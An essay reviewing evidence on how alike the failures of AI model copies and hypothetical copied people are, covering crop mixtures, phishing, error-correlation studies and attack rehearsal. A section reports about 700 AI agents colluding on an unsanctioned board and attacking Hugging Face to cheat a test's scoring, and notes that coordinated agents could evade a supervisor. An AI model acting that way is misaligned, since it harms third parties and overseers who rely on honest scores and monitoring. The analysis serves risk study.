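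Uneven susceptibility can also keep a contagion going. Suppose a tenth of people belong to a close community where each believer convinces two others, while everywhere else each believer convinces half a person on average. The population average is 0.65, so the belief would die out if everyone were average. With the population divided this way, it can spread to about 80% of the community, or 8% of everybody.

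### Rice and corn

Researchers can test directly whether diversity protects crops by planting a single variety beside a mixture. For *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000), Zhu, Chen and colleagues worked with farmers in Yunnan, China, who planted mixed varieties in every rice field in five townships in 1998 and in ten the next year. Blast, a fungal disease, was 94% less severe in susceptible rice grown in mixtures than in single-variety plots, and the susceptible rice yielded 89% more.

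The researchers had mixed susceptible sticky rice with resistant hybrid rice, so some of the benefit came from placing susceptible plants beside resistant ones. A field of the resistant rice alone might have done well too, so the result doesn't show that any mixture is better than any single variety. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) give better evidence for diversity itself in *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*. They planted a row of sticky rice after every fourth row of hybrid rice, and blast fell by more than 90% on the sticky rice and by 30% to 40% on the hybrid as well.

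The hybrid could benefit partly because strains of blast specialise. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that in the Yunnan fields, strains adapted to one type of rice did poorly on the other. The height of the sticky rice may also have helped, since it stood 35 to 40 centimetres above its neighbours and may have dried faster.

Other studies found smaller benefits. *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice* (2024) pooled 38 publications and found that mixing cut the odds of blast by 80% in susceptible sticky rice and 34% in the more resistant hybrids. In another field trial, *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting*, the share of susceptible plants with blast fell from 22% to 9%, but the change in the resistant variety was small enough to be chance. According to ECHOcommunity,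 a site for agricultural development workers, some of the combinations tried in Yunnan did not control blast at all.

The pattern extends beyond rice. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies and found that diversity does protect hosts, though how much varies widely. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* covered 48 studies, mostly of animals, and found that parasites did somewhat worse on average in diverse populations. It found no clear effect on how much parasites' success varied, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

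A crop can also look varied but share one serious weakness. In the 1960s, seed companies adopted a type of corn that produces no pollen, so they no longer had to remove the tassels by hand. The trait came from the corn's cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and the companies bred that cytoplasm into hybrids that differed in their other genes. By 1970, 85% to 90% of American corn had this cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. Nobody knew that it also made the corn susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight.

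That year the disease spread from Florida to Minnesota and Canada, and some fields lost nearly everything. Yet the national harvest fell only about 15% short of the forecast, and drought caused part of that. Estimates differ, and Shike says in *When the Corn Died* that the blight ravaged 25% of the crop. Bauer explains that an epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a virulent fungus and suitable weather all at once. In the western Corn Belt, the drought that hurt the corn also held back the fungus.

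The epidemic lasted one year. In 1971 farmers planted more resistant seed than anyone had expected, though Bauer attributes the epidemic's end mostly to a cool, dry summer. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* praises the public researchers who helped to resolve it. The episode supports the fear behind premise 3, since a hidden flaw exposed most of a crop to one disease. It also shows that the share of a crop lost can be much smaller than the share that is vulnerable.

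### People can warn one another

Unlike corn plants, people can tell others what to watch for, and it takes only a few of them to raise an alarm.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed a large company for 15 months after it gave 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if criminals sent an email to 100 people in such a company, 8 to 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

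Variety makes it much more likely that somebody reports the email. If each of the 100 has an independent 8% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). If they all responded identically, that chance would be 92%. But variety also makes it more likely that somebody lets the criminal in. Which effect matters more depends on whether he can do his damage before the warning goes out.

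Experiments often leave out this protection. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, used a design that reduced the chance of employees warning one another. This is sensible for measuring individuals, but a larger share of employees may click in such a test than in a real attack on the whole staff.

Warning people about a false claim before they hear it can also slow its spread. *IPSR Model* (2025) is a mathematical model in which people who have been warned can still spread the claim but are less likely to. If the warning reaches everyone and works well enough, R falls below 1.

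General lessons seem to protect people less than a warning about a particular attack. In the *Phishing in Organizations* study, employees who saw a training page after falling for a fake email became more likely to fall for later ones. The researchers suspect a false sense of security, because 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. At UC San Diego, training of this kind reduced the chance of clicking by only 2%.

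Attackers also learn. Unlike a fungus, which changes through random mutation, a swindler can see which story worked in the morning and improve it by the afternoon. Warnings can also do harm, and news of the *Pokémon* seizures apparently made more children ill. Only 68% of the reports in *Phishing in Organizations* were accurate, so the company needed a filter and a few specialists to sort them. People's warnings to one another are much more useful when someone is responsible for checking them.

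### Protection that doesn't require different minds

A scammer who calls a woman to say her grandson is in jail will fail if the grandson is sitting in her kitchen. Her mind may work the same way as the last victim's, but she knows something that victim didn't. Such local knowledge protects people against many false stories, but not against tricks that work regardless of what they know.

Rival institutions give people access to information that someone would like to hide. An opposition party gains votes by exposing a government's lie, and a newspaper gains readers. German radio began to help the Nazis only after Hitler took control of it, although its listeners were the same as before.

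Competition can keep institutions different. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if every film awards show chose the same winners, people would watch only the first, so the later shows would have a reason to choose differently. But competition can also make institutions more alike. They describe a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which each firm does better by switching to a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate than its own, but the firms together then hire worse candidates than before. Rival newspapers that all check their facts with one AI model could have the same problem.

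Uneven exposure protected much of the corn in 1970, and it protects people who miss a harmful message because they are asleep, offline or watching another channel. It also gives everyone else time to react. The corn blight took from February to late August to reach the northern states, whereas a message can reach a billion phones in an hour. But time helps only if somebody can see the harm, and for centuries few smokers connected their illnesses with tobacco.

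None of these protections requires people to have different brains. A population of copies could keep some of them if its members had different information, answered to rival employers and received new messages at different times. Humanity could also lose them even if people's minds stayed as varied as they are now. So premise 4, humanity's survival, is hard to use on either side of the argument. If people have come through wars and manias mainly because news travelled slowly and governments had rivals, their survival is weak evidence of how much their mental differences protect them.

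### Whether one combined system could replace variety

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a uniform system can have the benefits of variety if it combines many different judgments. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 job candidates, using estimates of quality that contained random error. Firms that all relied on the same estimate of each candidate hired the worst candidates on average. Firms that each made their own estimates did better, and firms that shared the average of those estimates did best, because every decision used information from all the firms.

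The five accountants could copy this by voting on every email and all acting on the majority's verdict. If their errors are independent, the majority misjudges 0.9% of fraudulent emails. The chance that a criminal gets at least one password falls from 41% to 0.9%, and the average loss on fake invoices falls from $500 to about $43. The risk to the pension fund stays the same, because they already voted on it. But where a payment needs all five signatures, the risk rises from one in 100,000 to 0.9%, because all five now sign whenever the majority is wrong.

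Combining judgments is therefore at least as good as variety except when preventing total failure, where safety depends on somebody remaining unaffected. This exception still holds if the accountants are partly alike, since all five would be wrong on 0.3% of emails if they judged separately and on 4.8% if they voted. Voting also requires that people can examine an input safely before they act on it, so it would not help against a picture that disabled everyone who looked at it.

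An attacker who keeps sending random emails would need about ten tries to fool a set of copies, 117 to fool the combined system and 100,000 to fool five independent accountants at once. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a milder version of this problem, in which candidates raise their scores without becoming better workers. They accept that one algorithm gives everybody a single big target, but reply that a system that averages many scores is harder to game, because a trick that works on one score moves the average only a little. Averaging would also make a system harder to attack, but an attacker who did fool it would fool everyone who relies on it.

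Their argument that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people jobless carries over less well, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. A trick that fools one person can be used again on the next, so the number of victims isn't fixed. They say their argument is mostly about settings like hiring and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

Hedden and Raghavan also raise an objection to monoculture that they consider perhaps the most compelling, and it applies more strongly to defence than to hiring. Suppose there are two remedies for a new kind of fraud, and everyone uses whichever has worked better so far. If everyone shares one record of results, a few unlucky early failures can make them all abandon the better remedy for good. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, a population with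 one shared record is more likely to misidentify the better option than one divided into groups.

In hiring, the problem is smaller because firms can't all employ the same person, so they have to try candidates lower on the list. No such limit forces people to try different remedies for a fraud. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little randomness, or a minority willing to take risks, would provide much of the benefit of separate groups. The groups would also have to compare their results eventually, or the better remedy would help only the people who found it.

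## How alike copies of one AI model behave

Variety makes some kinds of failure rarer and others more common, so the harm from copying depends on how much variety copies lose. Researchers can't measure this loss in people because no copied people exist. But companies run thousands of copies of the same AI model at once, and researchers can count how often those copies fail together.

### Four degrees of likeness

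A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. What it writes depends on the numbers it acquired in training, the text in front of it and chance. Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices, and a criminal forges one with wording that makes the model likely to approve it. How many copies the invoice fools depends on how alike they are:

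- *Exact copies given the same input.* If the random picks also match, every copy writes the same words. The invoice fools all of them or none, and the error correlation, ρ, is 1.
- *Copies with random variation in their output.* If the model has a 95% chance of approving the invoice, about 95% of copies will approve it. If the chance is 50%, about half will. All the copies have the flaw, but they don't all fail because of it.
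- *Copies with different instructions or histories.* One copy may have instructions to query every new supplier, and another may have read about the same fraud an hour ago. These diverged copies share only the failures that don't depend on what each has read.
- *Different models trained on similar data.* A trick that relies on a quirk of one model should fail on another. But the models may share mistakes that were common in the text they learned from, and all of them may fail on questions that are hard for any mind.

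### Asking the same question again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it answered each version in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86%.

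The drop is much smaller than it would be if copies made errors independently. If each try had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on a few questions.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, a single try failed 2.2% of the time, and four tries at the same question all failed 2.1% of the time. If the tries were independent, all four would fail about once in four million times. A rate of 2.1% is possible only if, on nearly every question, the copies either all fail or all succeed, and the figures imply a ρ above 0.9. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least reliable model, fail far more often but also disagree more, with an implied ρ of about 0.6.

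More reasoning doesn't always remove the failures that copies share. When GPT-6.2 Astra used its low reasoning setting, the rate of single failures rose to 5.1%, but the rate of four failures in a row stayed at 2.1%. The extra reasoning had prevented mistakes that only some copies made, but not those they all made. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, more reasoning reduced both rates. All these failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

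Runs of the same model also make similar errors when they estimate quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 downloadable models. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty runs were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The average of thirty runs typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than that of a single run. Raising the models' randomness setting changed the error of the average by about 1% at most.

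Random variation helps so little because it only scatters the answers around the model's usual mistake, and averaging doesn't remove that mistake. These models were small compared with the leading ones of 2026, but copies of GPT-6.2 Astra were at least as similar to one another.

### Changing the question or the instructions

The versions in each of Kelly and colleagues' families differed in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. A model that failed on one version usually succeeded on the others. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had only one. The correlation between a model's failures on different versions was just 0.09 to 0.20.

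Different models often failed on the same version of a question. In one family of questions that tested spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three versions caused 11 failures in 324 tries. In that family, changing the question slightly mattered more than changing the model. This sensitivity could help a company whose copies each see something slightly different, but it helps much less against a criminal, who can find a version that makes the model fail and send it to every copy.

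Different instructions can also make copies behave less alike, though not reliably. Hossain and colleagues had five small models judge pairs of answers under two styles of instruction. On one set of questions, the same model under the two styles shared fewer errors than different models did on average, but on another set it shared more. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy in a team its own instructions, and the team's estimates improved so little that the gain could be due to chance.

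The kind of mistake may explain the difference. A model that miscounts overlapping keys in one picture may count them correctly when they are arranged differently. But if it has learned a population figure for a country that is ten times too high, it will probably keep giving that figure unless its instructions correct it.

Letting copies talk to one another didn't correct such errors either. Over three rounds of discussion, the estimates within Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams became 93% less spread out, but the copies' shared error hardly changed. When students saw one another's guesses, their guesses also became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group.

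### Different models, similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder test with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* found that much of the excess agreement disappears when the baseline allows for difficult questions and tempting wrong answers.

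Kim and his co-authors also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20% got none, far fewer than with one model but far more than with independent rankings. Some of that 20% were probably poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject, so shared error doesn't account for all of it.

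The correlation was even higher for forecasts. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation (0.78).

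That figure overstates how much bias the models share. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. But the three models did share at least one real bias, since all of them tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

The models in these two studies are now old, but newer ones also make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They also found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about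 as correlated as those of three Google models.

Good models don't always make the same mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' errors on 62 tasks and found correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 within a group of eight models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. However, 62 tasks is a small test.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often every model fails at once, which can't be determined from correlations between pairs of models. On 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), all 67 models from 21 providers were wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The models look more like a population with a common defect than one whose failures vary smoothly.

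Seventeen questions is a small sample, however, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong. Multiple-choice tests can instead hide shared errors, because among dozens of models at least one will probably guess the right option. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, every model tested got the same 12.7% of them wrong.

| What differs between the two minds | Source | Error correlation | What ten are worth |
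|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | By definition | 1 | 1 |
| Random variation (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Calculated from Kelly and colleagues | Above 0.9 | At most 1.1 |
| Random variation (small models estimating quantities) | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Random variation (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | Calculated from Kelly and colleagues | About 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Details of the question | Kelly and colleagues | 0.09–0.20 | 3.6–5.5 |
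| The model (nine judges) | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The model (three leading judges of 2026) | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| The model (small models estimating quantities) | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| The model (three older forecasters) | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Most rows aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič give the fairest comparison of copies with different models, since they measured both on the same questions. Ten copies of one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent minds, and ten different models were equivalent to 1.6. At least for averaging estimates, different AI models were already close to being copies.

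### Errors that models share with people

Spiro's evidence that models inherited human biases is weaker than the correlation of 0.87 suggests. On technology questions, models and human forecasters both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points before ChatGPT appeared. But the correlation covers only five subject areas, and unrelated patterns would produce one that strong about one time in 19, just short of the usual standard of one in 20.

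In other tasks, people and models have different weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues gave people 315 candidate questions, and people did worst on mathematics and procedures (76% right) and best on vision (84%). The 18 models, tested on a smaller set, got 98% right on mathematics and procedures and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The researchers wrote all the questions to make models fail, so the scores don't show whether people or models are better. Still, the reversed order of difficulty suggests that learning from human writing doesn't give a model all the weaknesses of human minds, or all their strengths.

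### Seven hundred agents join an attack

In July 2026, many copies of one AI model misbehaved together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

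The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They recognised that the attack was unethical but joined because they expected it to help the group.

The share affected, f, depends on which agents are counted. It is 58% if we take 700 out of 1,200, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and the 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI had launched. Most of the others may never have found the board, so they didn't necessarily resist anything.

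None of these figures is an error correlation, because ρ measures how f varies from one input to another, and a single event gives only one value of f. The 700 agents also weren't making independent decisions. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some recruited others or assigned them work. To estimate a correlation, researchers would need to give isolated copies many different opportunities to misbehave and record how many took each one. Repeating the test with copies that could communicate would show how much contact adds to the correlation.

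Still, the incident shows a kind of joint failure that quiz questions can't. The agents had different tasks and took on different roles, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. A supervisor looking only for copies doing the same thing could have missed that they were working towards the same end.

### What carries over to copied people

Exact copies of a person would by definition make the same mistakes, apart from any randomness in how brains work. Human experiments suggest that this randomness would make little difference. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess facts about the world and later, without warning, to guess again. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy only about a tenth as much as averaging guesses from two people. When the guesses were three weeks apart, it helped about a third as much. People, like models,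 therefore have lasting errors that a second try doesn't remove, though time weakens some of them. Copies of a person who had lived apart for three weeks would probably correct one another's errors more than copies made that morning, but less than strangers would.

The sizes of the correlations don't carry over to people, because they depend heavily on the questions asked and the models' worst weaknesses are often in tasks that people find easy. The agents' readiness to join the attack is also a poor guide to how copied people would behave. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which may explain part of that readiness.

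A copy of a chatbot normally starts each conversation in the same state, so the same trick can fool it every time unless someone saves a warning for it. A copied person who had been cheated would remember it, and as such experiences built up, the copies would grow less alike each year. But they would all keep the original's childhood, schooling and temperament, whereas a paragraph of new instructions can considerably change a model's behaviour.

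The variety among AI models is also a poor guide to the variety among people. On the items that Kohli used to test nine AI judges, the effective number was 2.18 for the models and 5.79 for human annotators. The comparison is biased in favor of people, because Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct. If most annotators made the same mistake, it would have been counted as correct, and models that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

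## How much worse a population copied from a few originals would be

A company that could copy people could copy more than one person. A billion workers copied from five originals, or twenty, would keep some human variety. How much would depend on how many originals there are, how alike they are and how evenly the company copies them.

### What each extra original adds

Suppose k originals each supply an equal share of a very large population, and each fails on the same average share of inputs, p. If we pick two members at random, there is a 1 in k chance that they are copies of the same original, in which case their failures have a correlation of r. Otherwise their correlation is ρ, the same as between two ordinary people. The average correlation is therefore ρ + (r − ρ)/k, and the variance of the share affected is

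Var(f) = p(1 − p)[ρ + (r − ρ)/k].

The effective number of the copied population is 1 divided by the quantity in square brackets. If copies of one original always fail together, r is 1. Then, with the illustrative ρ of 0.2 used earlier, one original gives an effective number of 1, five give 2.8 and twenty give 4.2. All of humanity has an effective number of 5, so by this measure twenty people would preserve more than four fifths of human variety. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expected most emulations to be copies of the few hundred most productive people. Three hundred originals, copied equally, would have an effective number of 4.9.

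Copies add some variety as they diverge. If r fell to 0.6, one original would give an effective number of 1.7, and five would give 3.6.

The effective number has a lower ceiling for AI models than for these imaginary people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models from different developers on questions about common misconceptions. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. With these values, the formula gives an effective number of at most 1.5 for runs of one model and at most 2.1 for an equal mixture of all four. Adding more models that were equally alike could not raise it above 2.5. In a simulated betting market, raising the number of copies from five to forty made no clear difference to accuracy, which stayed between 66% and 70%.

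### When one original dominates

The formula holds only when every original supplies the same number of copies. If the numbers differ, 1/k becomes the sum of the squares of the originals' shares. Suppose one person supplies 90% of the population and nineteen others supply equal shares of the rest. The effective number is 1.2, barely more than if everyone were a copy of the same person. It would still be 1.2 if the remaining tenth were ordinary people, all different.

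Market forces could produce such a lopsided population quickly. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes AI reproduction as rapid, cheap and potentially industrial. Imagine twenty originals with equal shares of the population, one of whom is slightly better at the job employers most want done. If that person's copies doubled in number every month while the others' numbers stayed the same, they would make up more than 90% of the population within eight months.

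Bostrom and Shulman also point out that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either restrict the practice or change the rule of one person, one vote. Otherwise the owner of a popular original could win an election by making more copies, and any trick that fooled the original could decide the result.

### How often everyone would fail

How often one input would defeat the whole population depends on whether the truth is closer to smooth variation or to one common defect that 2.2% of inputs trigger. Both patterns, described earlier, have a p of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.2.

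If all copies of an original respond identically, total failure occurs when an input defeats every original. In the smooth pattern, the chance of this for k originals is

(0.4/4) × (1.4/5) × (2.4/6) × …,

with one factor for each original. The factors rise because an input that has already defeated several people is probably a strong one. With a common defect, the chance is 1/46 + (45/46) × 0.08ᵏ, since one input in 46 defeats everybody and each of the others defeats any given person 8% of the time.

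| Originals, equally copied | Effective number | Inputs that defeat more than half (smooth) | Inputs that defeat everyone (smooth) | Inputs that defeat everyone (common defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.5% | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| All humanity | 5 | 2.3% | practically none | 2.2% |

If failures vary smoothly, moving from one original to twenty makes total failure about 2,400 times rarer. If people share a defect, five originals already provide nearly all the possible protection, because every additional person has the defect too. The rate of total failure with two originals is 2.8% in both patterns, and the patterns differ only from the third original onwards.

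These figures complicate the argument that copying adds little danger because people already share their flaws. In the common-defect population, copying one person makes total failure four to five times as common. In the smooth population, total failure goes from practically never happening to happening on one input in ten. Copying therefore adds less danger if humanity is already a monoculture, but only because the danger is already serious without it.

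The number of originals can also be misleading by itself. If one person supplied 90% of the copies and nineteen others supplied the rest, the whole population would fail together as rarely as it would with twenty equal originals. But at least 90% of the population would fail together on 10% of inputs.

Copies might also live alongside people instead of replacing them. In that case, adding copies can't make total failure more common, because an input would still have to fool every human. The danger would come from what the fooled copies did to everyone else. If they ran the power stations and the banks, the people who weren't fooled might not be able to do much about it.

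### Rehearsing an attack

The calculations so far assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose them. Someone with a copy of a digital mind can save its state, try a trick, restore the saved state and try a different one. A swindler can't make a human listener forget a bungled story and start again. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could use exact copies to find psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack, then use it on an "entire copy clan".

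If each trick has an independent 10% chance of working, 22 attempts give an attacker a 90% chance of finding one that does, and 44 attempts raise the chance to 99%. An original that fails on only 10% of ordinary inputs can therefore fail on nearly all the inputs an attacker sends.

Fraudsters who target people also practise on one victim before trying others, but a trick that fools one person is less likely to fool the next than it would be among copies. If it has fooled one randomly chosen person, it will fool another with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is 28% with the values used here. For copies, r replaces ρ, and the probability is 100% if they are exact and 64% if they have diverged until r is 0.6.

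Using several originals protects a population less if the attacker can practice on each of them. He would have to try about 24,000 random tricks to find one that fools all twenty originals in the smooth population. But if he can tell which original each worker was copied from, he can fool every worker by finding a separate trick for each original, which would take about 200 attempts in all. An employer could make this harder by hiding that information.

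An attacker may not have to steal a copy, because anyone can download some AI models and experiment on them in private. Companies that keep their models on their own servers still let customers start fresh conversations, though the companies can watch for suspicious attempts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptography, cites a finding that prompts which get one model to break its rules often work on others. It adds that human systems can also fail together, but that AI agents seem to have less natural diversity than people.

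### Repairing every copy at once

A defender can rehearse too, then replace every copy with a corrected one almost at once. Teaching eight billion people to recognise a new fraud would take far longer, and many would forget.

Suppose an original has 50 flaws, each triggered by a different 0.2% of inputs, so it fails on 10% of inputs. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs will find about 86% of the flaws. If the operator repairs those without creating new ones, the failure rate p falls to about 1.4%. After 3,000 tests, it falls to about 0.025%.

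Repairing a population of copies could therefore make it safer than humanity in one respect. If 2.2% of inputs defeat every human, they would also defeat the copies, whichever originals were chosen, but an operator might remove this flaw from the copies while ordinary people still had it.

Real flaws are unlikely to be so uniform. A flaw that appears on only one input in a million would probably escape 3,000 random tests, and a patient attacker would look for that kind. The attacker also needs to find only one flaw that the tester missed.

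When copies of one model write, guard and test a program, they may all overlook the same mistake, a problem that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses in software security. A company that relied on copies of one engineer to check one another's work would have a similar problem, however many copies it employed.

Different programmers can share a mistake too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 48 programs written by AI agents passed 200 acceptance tests, but 21 of them then failed at least once on a million further inputs. Many had made the same geometry error, using the circle through three points when the instructions required the smallest circle containing them. The error appeared in programs written in three languages and by different companies' agents.

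The researchers then grouped the programs into every possible set of three and had each set vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per set. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst set of three only 419 times, so voting prevented most of the failures from one very bad program. It could not help when at least two members of a set made the same mistake. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so no input made all of them fail.

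The ability to change every copy at once is also dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An operator can update a few copies first and watch what happens, but the rest keep the old flaw in the meantime.

Saved states would allow another kind of repair. If a cult recruited a digital mind, the mind's operator could restore the version from the day before, though that would not recover any money the mind had already given away. The recruited mind might also object, since changing a mind's motives can remove its wish to reverse the change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes to it.

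### One careful original or several different ones

When only the average loss matters, as with the accountants' fake invoices, copies of one person who fell for 5% of frauds would lose half as much as a varied population that fell for 10%. An employer worried about ordinary mistakes would have good reason to copy the most careful person available.

Finding that person would take a lot of testing. In the hospital phishing study described earlier, 44% of employees clicked on none of the fake emails during eight months. But someone who clicks on 5% of such emails would get through ten of them without a click about 60% of the time, so a clean record on a short test is weak evidence that a person is unusually hard to fool.

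Choosing several careful people would reduce variety if they were all careful in the same way. Suppose an employer picks five originals who each fail on 5% of inputs instead of 10%. If they are otherwise as varied as everyone else, the chance that all five fail together in the smooth pattern falls from 0.3% to 0.1%. But if the employer's tests select people with the same training and habits, so that ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, that chance is 1.1%, nearly four times the original 0.3%, even though average harm has halved.

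Something similar can happen when developers improve an AI model. Begin and colleagues compared a model with 70 billion parameters before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. Its error rate fell from 32% to 22%, but the correlation between the errors of different runs rose from 0.47 to 0.75. If the share of runs that err varies smoothly from question to question, the chance that all ten runs err on a question rose from about 6% to about 11%. The researchers used only 50 questions per trial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a smaller model showed a similar rise in correlation.

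More capable models may also resemble one another more. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no clear difference. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons.

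Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, replacing random traders with more copies kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every copy the same false commentary that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of copies, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline.

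The commentary told the copies to trade on the lower value, so they failed partly because they followed instructions. The false commentary didn't affect the random traders only because they couldn't read it. No market contained a mix of models, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety would have helped. It does show that agreement between copies can be an advantage or a danger, depending on the quality of the information they share.

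### Giving originals different experience

People can also try to create variety. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how to train several AI models so that they rarely all misjudge the same person. If one model has probability q of misjudging a person, and k models learn from separate random samples of data, the chance that they all misjudge that person is only qᵏ.

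Training five models on the same data may help much less, depending on what causes the errors. Some errors come from random choices made during training, and retraining with new random choices can remove them. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that every model fails then shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows. Other errors come from gaps in the data and affect every model trained on it.

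Suppose one job applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but excellent qualification, and a model rejects such applicants unless its training data includes one. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none. If five firms train their models on the same sample, there is a 37% chance that all five reject every applicant with the qualification. If each firm collects its own sample of 1,000, that chance falls to 0.7% (0.37⁵).

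But the firms could pool their 5,000 records and share one model. The chance that everyone rejects these applicants would again be 0.7%, and the chance that any particular firm rejects them would fall from 37% to 0.7%. Against this kind of error, one original with wide experience is as good as five with narrow experience at preventing total failure, and it makes far fewer errors in individual decisions. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can make such joint failures rarer. The shared model would still be riskier if it had some other flaw that more data didn't fix.

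It is also hard to tell which differences between minds will make their failures less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* used file compression to measure how differently 38 models wrote their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, since texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. Pairs of models that wrote more differently were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once the analysis controlled for differences in how the models wrote.

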